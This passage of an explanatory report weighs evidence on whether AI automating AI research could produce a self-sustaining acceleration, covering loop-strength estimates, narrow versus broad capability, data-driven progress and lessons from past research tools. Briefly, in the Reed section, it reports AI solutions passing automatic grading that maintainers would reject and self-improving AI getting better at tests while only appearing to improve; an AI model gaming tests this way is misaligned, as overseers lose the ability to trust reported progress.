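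Later surveys at Anthropic suggest the same thing. Employees reported twice as much uplift with the company's best internal model as with Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that doubling would meet the condition if the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. But these are the informal polls that METR distrusts, and they too measure people's productivity rather than research effort.

The other two inputs are almost as uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the high end of the published estimates, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. The same 9 percent would then be enough for a self-sustaining loop. But research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, since the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If spending on AI workers made up 5 percent of research costs and their number were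 growing at that rate, total research effort would grow 4.5-fold a year. The threshold would then rise to about 21 percent if efficiency kept tripling each year.

The value of 6.5 also depends on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute have interchangeable effects on capability. Some algorithmic gains seem to depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, so the true response to better algorithms could be different. The calculation is weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold, and is most useful for showing what companies would have to measure.

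A feedback loop above 1 might not stay there. AI might quickly improve one part of training while another, equally costly part stayed the same. Even if the first part became free, the total cost would only halve, and the acceleration would end. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and consider them very likely.

### Naam's larger gap

At a strength of 0.56, the loop would have to be 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. He presents this as the best reading of current data, and he credits the model by Cunningham and colleagues in his chart of the loop's strength.

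The same model does give a gap of that size if one estimates e from companies' spending instead of surveys. Better AI helps research partly by making each AI worker more useful. Older estimates of the tradeoff between training compute and inference compute imply that one more ECI point helps as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies of a model. How much this adds to total research effort depends on how important AI workers are. Cunningham and colleagues measure that importance by AI workers' share of research spending, on the reasoning that a company that spends well will spend more on the inputs that contribute more.

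If a tenth of research spending goes to running AI workers, one ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, and the strength of the loop is between 0.1 and 0.2. As Naam claims, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

No company publishes the share of its research spending that goes to AI workers, and that share may be rising fast. If it were half, the same calculation would give a loop strength of 0.5 to 1. Companies could therefore close most of Naam's gap by reassigning their budgets, without any change in how hard ideas are to find. The spending method may also understate what AI contributes if companies have not yet adjusted their spending to how useful AI has become. Its estimates of how many extra copies a better model is worth draw on research from 2023, before current agents existed.

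Naam expects AI to improve very rapidly compared with almost any other technology. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

### What a weaker loop can do

A feedback loop with a strength below 1 speeds up progress more the closer its strength is to 1. At a strength of 0.56, each 1 percent of efficiency gained from outside inputs leads to another 0.56 percent, which leads to another 0.31 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. If outside inputs kept growing at their usual rate, algorithmic progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as it would be with no loop. At a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, it would be only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

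*Iron Makes Iron* (2026) quotes METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. This finding is compatible with a loop that would slow down if the number of people and the amount of compute stopped growing. The gap between 0.56 and Naam's range matters more for timelines than whether either figure is below 1.

In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add the chips and data that companies can buy with the revenue from better models. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, this spending would have to add another 0.44 for the acceleration to sustain itself. They have not estimated how much it adds, which would require estimating five more elasticities.

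### A shrinking share of human tasks

Any model that combines all research effort into one quantity treats many weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

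Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI improves, the human-only share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. He separates capability progress, which lets AI take on new tasks, from efficiency progress, which lets a company get more work from the same chips on tasks that AI can already do.

Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains can sustain an acceleration alone. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the tasks people still do limit the pace. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more and more tasks. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two versions of r, one for each kind of progress, to both be above 1.

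Tadepalli uses a growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year for efficiency and 2.4-fold for research staff. On a logarithmic scale, these are yearly rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and Tadepalli divides the first by the second to get 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks and how much of each AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He estimates from how long people needed for the tasks in METR's test suite that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. If only humans could do 50 percent of the work, one doubling would reduce that share to 20 percent and a second would reduce it to 8 percent. He attributes slightly under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. The resulting version of r is 3.45.

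The remaining human tasks still hold back research. If 10 percent of the tasks still require people and AI labor is unlimited, research output could reach about 370 times what people would produce without AI at Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks (0.61), but only 10 times at an elasticity of zero. His capability figure would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still above 1.

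Tadepalli then drew each input at random from a plausible range 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. The efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. According to his analysis, better data on the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and better data on all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

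The finding that capability is growing fast enough assumes that tasks differ only in length. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems. If some tasks that only humans can do are hard for reasons other than length, such as the lack of a clear score, AI systems with longer time horizons will automate less of the remaining work than Tadepalli calculates.

### The case for a runaway loop

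Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Clark, read much of the same evidence more favorably. They agree that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the threshold set by Cunningham and colleagues, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Their main argument is about what would happen after full automation.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than current models.

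To estimate the acceleration, they average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three areas of AI. This gives 1.40 for the response of progress to the number of researchers (b above) and 1.01 for the rate at which ideas get harder to find (1 − a). The growth rate of software quality is then proportional to quality raised to the power 0.39, the difference between these two numbers. Each doubling of quality makes it grow 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

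If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent trends suggest, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months, so a year of progress at the current pace would take about five weeks. This calculation leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of AI researchers, so it may underestimate the speedup.

But a value of 1.40 for b is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that doubling the number at most doubles the pace, because people duplicate one another's work. With r unchanged, reducing b to 1 would extend the 17 months to about 23, and reducing it to 0.5 would extend them to about 44. How quickly a runaway loop would become noticeable therefore depends on b as well as on the returns to research.

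Chan and colleagues also assume that r stays constant while software quality doubles more than eight times, a total improvement of about 360-fold. They acknowledge that physical and computational limits must eventually push r below 1, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. Economists have tested such models mostly on growth of a few percent a year.

Naam and Chan can both be right about the loop's strength, because Naam's figure describes the loop as it operates now, while Chan's 17 months begin only after AI has taken over all the research. Timelines then depend largely on whether the present, weaker loop brings full automation soon.

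### How long each cycle takes

The calculation by Chan and colleagues treats improvement as continuous, but a discovery can speed up AI research only after a company has built it into a working system. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time one cycle of the loop takes the "generation time". He shows that it determines whether growth could become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

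Ord describes an example from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The periods add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings.

Now suppose no cycle can take less than three months, perhaps because people have to build and test something. After cycles of 24, 12 and 6 months, every later cycle takes three months. Speed still increases 16-fold a year, but it never becomes infinite. This would be true even if each generation were much better than the last, because the result of a finite number of finite improvements is still finite.

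A minimum cycle time could also slow the acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe. In their calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. They suggest that companies could keep improving the same model after pretraining. Companies can also make an existing model cheaper to run. But Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods could go.

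Ord expects progress in a feedback loop to grow exponentially at first, at a rate set by human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, cycles would become shorter and the growth rate would rise. Once cycles could get no shorter, growth might continue at a faster but constant rate until AI approached some limit on its abilities.

He also warns against relying on the strength of the loop at one moment. A value above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is some evidence against it, but the value can change as AI improves. He therefore wants AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

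## Whether better algorithms would bring broader abilities

Calculations of the loop's strength usually treat AI capability as a single number, covering both skill at improving algorithms and the skills that would make AI useful to a hospital or a building firm. If these skills can improve separately, automated research might make AI much better at tasks AI companies can score but barely better at everything else. Timelines to automated research would then shorten more than timelines to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

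Suppose that, at the present pace, AI is eight years from being able to do most jobs, and that automated research triples the speed of algorithmic progress. If all the remaining progress comes from better algorithms, the wait falls to 2.7 years. If half of it comes from experience on the job, which accumulates no faster than before, the overall pace only doubles and the wait is four years. If it all comes from experience, the wait is still eight years.

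### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capability helps find more of them. This feedback loop can therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while broad capability barely improves.

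If algorithmic progress accelerates, whether broad ability accelerates too depends on how much each algorithmic gain adds to it. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. If every doubling adds 12 points to some measure of broad ability, that measure rises by 1 point a month, then 2, then 4. If the first doubling adds 12 points and each later one adds half as many as the one before, the measure rises by a steady 1 point a month even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

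Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimizing algorithms, while other practical skills depend on scarce data. They expect a narrow acceleration sooner than a broad one. AI might solve old puzzles in mathematics and find new materials through computational chemistry, while progressing slowly in messier fields. They admit that dividing skills this cleanly is a strong simplification, since the narrow skills would probably include much of software engineering, which is worth a lot economically.

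A narrow acceleration might also be one of the brief "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI improves only part of the training process. If that part starts as half the cost of a training run and AI halves its cost every three months, the cost of the whole run falls by 25 percent in the first quarter, 17 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third.

Parts that are already close to their limits offer even less. If efficiency triples every year, doubling the speed of a kernel that runs at half its maximum speed would equal about seven and a half months of progress, and a company could do it only once.

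A faster kernel only lowers the cost of running the same model. It doesn't improve the model's broad abilities unless the company spends the savings on something that does.

### Reed and Patel on learning from the world

Reed, a podcast host who used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to expect this kind of split. *The Goodhart Singularity* is named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data center would keep getting better at its tests while only appearing to approach superintelligence.

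Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they can practice. Programming is unusually easy to practice because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, so Reed compares current training to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. He thinks AI is in the same position with most jobs as it would be with programming if the internet had never existed.

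Companies could try to simulate the missing practice. Reed objects that automated researchers could not tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job rewarded the right things. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a popular coding test. He also argues, more tentatively, that some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Even with a more intelligent simulator, for example, nobody would know whether people will like a new restaurant until it opens.

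Reed concludes that problems worth solving come only from slow, expensive contact with the world. His case is strongest for work whose success depends on what customers, voters or opponents choose to do, and weaker for technical jobs with stable physical rules, where a good simulation may be possible. AI companies are also already selling their models to businesses, so some of this contact can happen while AI research is being automated. His argument is therefore stronger against a sudden leap by an isolated data center than against short timelines.

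Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reaches a similar view from how AI companies spend their money. They pay other firms to create environments where models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought the researcher had missed that people are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for each small part of their job in each lab.

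The usual answer is that companies only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn like people. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. But people often build things that can do what their designers can't. The programmers of the best chess engines, for example, would lose to them. Patel's evidence from spending is also ambiguous, because a company that expected to automate research soon might still teach its models Excel to earn revenue in the meantime.

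Patel expects the main gains after human-level AI to come from continual learning, in which models keep learning as they work. Copies of a model would do many different jobs and pool what they learned, though he thinks the first thousand AI consultants would learn much more from their work than the next thousand. He thinks human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years, but he still expects AI that can do nearly all knowledge work within a decade or two.

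Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, counters in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models could transform the economy without continual learning, because people would reorganize work around what the models can already do.

### Millidge on progress from better data

Both Reed and Patel cite Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit better algorithms with whatever progress more compute can't explain, when much of it came from better data. His example is Qwen3, which performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite a practically identical design and training setup. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to a larger dataset that is much closer to benchmark tasks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better data as part of "algorithmic progress" and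 calls the term a bit of a misnomer.

If Millidge is right, the past rate of algorithmic progress partly reflects how quickly people collected, filtered and wrote training examples. AI companies have paid doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and show their reasoning. An AI that invented better optimizers would not replace that work. Gains from data may also be less general than gains from better algorithms, since training on math problems mostly helps with math.

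Millidge said he had no detailed evidence, but proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's website, describes a small experiment of this kind. The experiment combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and switching to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

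Because the two gains overlapped, together they came to 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give. Data therefore account for about half to nine tenths of the doublings in efficiency, depending on which change one counts first.

Those shares may not hold for leading models. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they benefit more from careful filtering. Many design changes also helped by letting much larger models train without breaking down, which a small experiment can't detect. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, synthetic data and examples written by experts.

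Even if data explain most past progress, AI could still speed up future progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could find many of these improvements by experiment. They could filter the data in a new way, train a model and see if it does better. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, while AI might go on producing data for the later stages of training. Millidge's claim therefore supports the skeptics mainly where AI can't produce the missing data.

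### Whether AI can make its own practice problems

Reed cites an account by Mechanize in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure in a leading model. Fixing 10,000 failures this way would take one engineer roughly 200 years. Ten thousand AI agents could do it in a week if they worked at the same speed and built equally good environments.

Agents already build coding environments. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one agent sets up the environment, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. In another system, agents break working environments to create errors. Researchers have also built environments for scientific tools and video games, but most are for coding. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) applies the idea to AI research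 by generating tasks in which an agent practices training other models.

This progress is fastest where a program can check the answer, so its breadth depends largely on whether practice with checkable problems improves other abilities. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Where and What to Reward* (2026) by training versions of a small model with different kinds of reinforcement learning, each using 5,000 prompts. Some versions were rewarded for correct answers. Another answered open-ended chat prompts and was rewarded by a second model that had learned what people prefer.

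| Further training | Math (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Math problems with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Questions from many fields with checked answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Chat prompts scored for human preference | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on math improved conversation scores a good deal, but only about half as much as training on chat. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions still didn't close the gap, scoring 30.3 percent on conversation. This fits Reed's view fairly well, since the extra improvement from chat training relied on judgments that came from people. But Yin and colleagues studied only small models, another AI model graded the conversations, and pleasing a judge in conversation is very different from doing a job.

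Agents that train other models show a similar but less consistent pattern. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results on PostTrainBench, the test in which agents tune small models. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol trained one model to score 93.5 percent on function calling (giving software correctly formatted commands), compared with 84 percent for the version released by the model's developer. On a test of open-ended requests, the agent's version scored 13.6 percent and the developer's 49.2 percent. Across all seven tests, the average was 36.5 percent for the agent and 44.8 percent for the developer.

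The averages probably overstate the agents' ability, because in Rank and colleagues' test an agent tunes a model for one benchmark at a time, while the developer's version has to handle every kind of task. However, a model tuned by an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.6 percent on health questions, compared with 29.6 percent for the developer's version, so agents can sometimes improve answers that have no single correct form.

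### Learning from fewer examples

A model that learned as quickly as a person would need far less practice. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, just by optimizing for benchmark scores, might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating the model as it works. Narrow progress could then quickly lead to broad progress. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses less confidence that systems good at exploiting existing methods would also create fundamentally new ones.

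Reed replies that efficient learning doesn't help without relevant data. He also doubts that isolated researchers could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems. The second point seems weaker, because a company could keep whole subjects out of a model's training and then measure how quickly the model learned them. People also learn to run companies, though human evolution included no practice at it.

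Reed's point about missing data still holds, but it would matter less for a system that learned like a person, which might need months in a job instead of a vast collection of examples. The remaining delay would depend on how long actions take to show results. A thousand agents that each ran a restaurant for a year would gather a thousand years of experience, but they would not learn which restaurants would still be open in their third year.

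### How to test the two views

An AI company could test Reed's claim about the need for deployment by training two models with the same algorithms and compute, giving one data from customers' real work and the other only data that AI had produced internally. It could then put both into unfamiliar workplaces. If the second model did about as well as the first, Reed would be wrong.

Outsiders could instead watch abilities that are hard to train for directly. They could measure how much experience a model needs before it does an unfamiliar job as well as a new employee, or how often software maintainers accept its solutions that pass automatic tests. If algorithmic progress doubled its pace and these measures also began to improve twice as fast, narrow gains would be carrying over to broader abilities. If only benchmark scores sped up, that would support Reed's view. Testers would have to choose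 the unfamiliar jobs after training had finished, because a company that knew them in advance could build training environments for them.

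## What earlier research tools did for the pace of science

Earlier tools also saved researchers a lot of labor. Computers took over calculation, statistical software took over analyses once done by hand, and search engines replaced hours in the library. In AI research, deep-learning libraries spared people from working out the mathematics of training for each new model, architecture search automated part of neural network design, and coding assistants began writing code. Skeptics argue that each of these greatly reduced the work in some research task, yet nobody measured a matching increase in the pace of discovery.

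Some of these tools formed feedback loops. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of chip design. Engineers design chips with software that needs a lot of computing power, so better chips make the software run faster, which helps with the next design. This loop has never led to runaway progress, partly because chips also have to be manufactured, and design software doesn't speed that up.

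### Cheaper tools, costlier drugs

Drug research is an especially stark case. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, lists tools that companies adopted widely or that became orders of magnitude cheaper between 1950 and 2010, including DNA sequencing, computational chemistry and automated screening of chemicals. Over the same period, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, fell roughly 100-fold. ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law of steadily improving chips.)

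US regulators approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010 and have approved roughly twice as many a year since, while spending per drug grew enormously. The benefit to patients has risen less than the number of approvals, because more of the new drugs treat rare diseases and so help fewer people.

Scannell gives two main explanations. The first is that successful drugs eventually become cheap generics, which now fill more than 90 percent of US prescriptions. A new drug has to beat them, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where past research has failed. The second is that laboratory tests for these diseases poorly predict what will work in patients. Scannell argues that the accuracy of the tests generally matters more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates.

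A drop in the accuracy of laboratory tests can cancel out a 100-fold increase in testing. Suppose a company picks the candidate with the best laboratory score, and that scores and true benefits are both normally distributed. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the one it picks from 100 candidates will on average have a true benefit about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation falls to 0.33, the company has to test 10,000 candidates to get about the same result.

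Small training runs play a similar role in AI research, and running more of them helps little if their results don't hold for large models. But AI companies can change a training method without getting a regulator's approval or waiting for patients to recover. The drug industry's experience is therefore good evidence that huge savings on research tasks can fail to raise output, but weak evidence about how fast AI research will go.

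### Automated design of neural networks

AI researchers tried to automate an important part of their own work well before language models could write code. In neural architecture search, a program chooses the design of a neural network. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Neural Architecture Search* that people first define a search space, the set of designs the program may choose from. One popular search space contains 10¹⁸ designs. The program then picks candidates and estimates how well each would perform, often without training it fully.

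Researchers had worked on automating the design of neural networks since the late 1980s, but the field became popular only after a 2017 paper. In the early 2020s, they published more than 1,000 papers on it in two years. White and colleagues write that automated designs had already beaten the best human ones on many tasks, including ImageNet, a test of image recognition.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested how much of this success came from the search itself. They ran eight search methods on five image datasets and compared the designs each method found with designs drawn at random from the same search space, training both in the same way. Across the 40 combinations, searching improved accuracy by only about 0.14 percent on average, and in 13 of them the designs from the search did worse than the random ones.

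The training procedure mattered much more than the search. On one standard set of images, using a different procedure changed accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while the largest gain from searching was 0.69 points. Yang and colleagues concluded that most of the recent gains in the field had come from people improving the training procedure.

Random designs did well because experts had already filled the search spaces with good options. When Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the popular space, the scores ranged from 96.2 to 97.6 percent. Li (2019) similarly found in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that random search that dropped weak candidates early did at least as well as a leading method on an image test and a language test.

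Large language models made architecture search harder, because pretraining one costs too much to repeat for thousands of candidates. *AutoML in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) found only one benchmark for efficiently comparing search methods on language tasks, and none of its roughly 14,000 designs was a modern Transformer. *Are Large Language Models the New Interface for Data Pipelines?* (2024) still described limited advances in finding architectures for language models. Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the gains in training efficiency up to 2023 to the Transformer, which human researchers developed in the same year that architecture search became popular.

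This is the best historical case for the skeptics, because the tool automated the kind of work that produced the largest known advance, yet people still made that advance. But Yang and colleagues tested only methods that could finish a search in under four days on one chip, so their results may not apply to searches that need more compute. The old programs could also choose only from options that people had written. An AI agent can write any design, which gives it a better chance of finding something new but also many more bad designs to rule out.

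### Scientists who use AI

Studies of AI's effect on science have to infer it mostly from publications. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Using titles and abstracts, a language model they trained identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75 percent, that used AI.

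Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

As a group, though, the AI papers covered less ground. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how widely batches of papers were spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.6 percent less widely than batches of other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to engage with one another. The range of topics seems to have narrowed mainly because scientists use AI where data are plentiful, which leaves out questions such as the origins of natural phenomena.

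The threefold difference in output is probably not all due to AI, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish the cause. The narrowing is modest and applies to AI papers rather than science as a whole. AI papers don't remove topics from the literature unless scientists drop other work to write them.

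*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and received more citations in both the short and long run, though the benefit depended on how scientists used it. These results are compatible with the narrowing, since each AI paper could be more original than average while AI papers as a group still cluster around the same topics.

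Neither study provides much evidence about today's coding agents. Hao and colleagues mostly studied years before large language models, and they left out computer science and mathematics. Publication records also omit AI help that authors don't mention. A controlled comparison inside a research organization would be better evidence. A 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student on AI in materials research appeared to provide one, but MIT disowned it in 2025.

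### Why more papers may not mean more progress

Even if AI tripled the number of papers, science might not advance three times as fast. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between paper output and scientific progress the "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published per year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they cite, progress stayed constant or slowed.

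One of these measures is a survey in which scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. They rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the vast growth in funding and staff. Another measure is how old discoveries are when they win the prize. In 1970, about 90 percent of the prizewinning work had appeared in the previous 20 years. By 2015, the share had fallen to 50 percent.

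Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scientific progress is slowing partly because researchers publish too many papers. Scientists can read only so many, so when a field publishes more, readers fall back on work that is already famous and new ideas go unnoticed. Search engines such as Google Scholar seem to have made this worse. Universities also reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, which encourages safe projects. If this explanation is right, AI tools that make papers easier to write will add to the problem.

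AI can also add errors. Narayanan and Kapoor report that misuse of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before generative AI. Other scientists may spend years building on such results, because few people check the code behind a paper and journals have little reason to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help find these mistakes, but think institutions would have to encourage this.

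Much of this applies less to AI companies than to universities. A company doesn't have to persuade a whole field to read about a new training method before using it, and it loses money if the method doesn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that markets give software companies a stronger reason to fix errors than scientists have. They also say that some AI researchers now co-author close to 100 papers a year while the field's pace of progress seems mostly flat, though their claim about the pace is an impression rather than a measurement.

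### What a missing jump can tell us

A serious weakness of the historical argument is that nobody agrees on a unit of scientific progress. Citations, new terms and prizes are rough substitutes. For example, one citation-based measure of how "disruptive" papers are gives a low score to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures and earned its creators a Nobel Prize. A count of approved drugs gives a COVID vaccine that helped billions of people the same weight as a drug barely better than its predecessor.

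Even a perfect unit of scientific progress would not by itself show how much research tools helped, because problems may have become harder at the same time. If problems become twice as hard every decade while better tools make each researcher twice as productive, progress per researcher stays flat. It would also stay flat if the tools were useless and the problems had not changed. In the first case, however, progress per researcher would halve every decade without the tools.

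Scannell and Bosley (2016) argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that either powerful headwinds reversed the gains from better tools in drug research, or many of those gains were illusory. The history of chips supports the first explanation, since Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining the same rate of improvement took more and more researchers. The LessWrong post similarly describes extreme ultraviolet lithography, an advanced way of printing circuits, as a technology that kept Moore's law going without accelerating it.

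New tools also spread gradually. A tool that raised output by 20 percent over ten years would add less than 2 percent a year, which is easy to miss. Even in AI research, where algorithmic efficiency is a better unit of progress than most sciences have, measurements are imprecise. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The average rate is so uncertain that a moderate speedup from deep-learning libraries could easily have gone unnoticed.

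Earlier tools may have helped even though the pace of science shows no visible jump. A forecaster who extends the past trend is already assuming a steady supply of better tools, so AI will shorten timelines only if it helps more than earlier tools did. If it only makes up for the growing difficulty of research, progress will stay on trend.

The gains may also come late. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, recalls the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganized their work around computers. Blekhman expects a similar delay in biomedical research, where a grant takes 12 to 18 months and some mouse studies have to wait for the animals to grow old.

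His best example is Capable, a startup that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. AI research needs none of these things, and AI companies can reorganize quickly, so the delay there should be much shorter than the decade or more that computers took.

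### Tools that do every task

A more basic reply from forecasters who expect a large speedup is that the earlier tools each helped with a few tasks, and people still had to do the rest. A system that could do every research task would remove the limit set by human labor. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it was about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the predictions it disputed were about very different future systems.

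The LessWrong post gives rough figures. If AI can do half of the tasks in AI research, the effect is like doubling the number of researchers, and at 90 percent it is like having ten times as many. At 100 percent, people no longer limit the work, and the available chips might support the equivalent of 100 times the original workforce. By the same arithmetic, a tool that took over a tenth of the work would be like adding only 11 percent more researchers. One would therefore expect the first tools to have a small effect, even if complete automation would have a huge one.

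This is a good answer to anyone who uses history to rule out a speedup after full automation, but it is weaker for the period before that, which matters most for short timelines. People still direct or supervise all of Claude's research work at Anthropic, so the company is still in that earlier period, when tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole project.

Current AI also differs from earlier tools in that one system can search the literature, write code, analyze results and suggest the next experiment, so it can speed up a whole project without fully automating any task. Statistical software, however fast, could speed up only the analysis. The effects of earlier tools are therefore a better guide to tools that only speed up coding than to a system that helps with every part of the work.

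Full automation would not remove every limit either. More chemists would not have fixed the drug industry's unreliable laboratory tests, and more AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Because of these obstacles, the LessWrong post leaves the outcome open even for AI as good as the best human researchers. According to the post, progress might double for several years, or automation might only keep the existing pace going a little longer.

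## Whether AI has already sped up AI progress

None of the earlier research tools produced a measurable jump in the pace of discovery, but AI may have done so at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI assistance.

To show that AI had already sped up AI progress, METR needed evidence that progress had become faster and that AI assistance was the cause. Plotting model scores against time can reveal an acceleration but not its cause, because a company that starts using AI agents usually also buys more chips, hires more people and tries new training methods in the same year.

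### What public models show

Epoch AI found that the best scores on the ECI began to rise faster in 2024, and linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI coding tools were still weak then, so they probably contributed little to the speedup. From 2024 to September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 to 16 points a year, with no obvious second acceleration.

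METR's time horizons showed a similar pattern in early 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line at a 50 percent success rate, but well within the margin of error, and about on the trend line at 80 percent.

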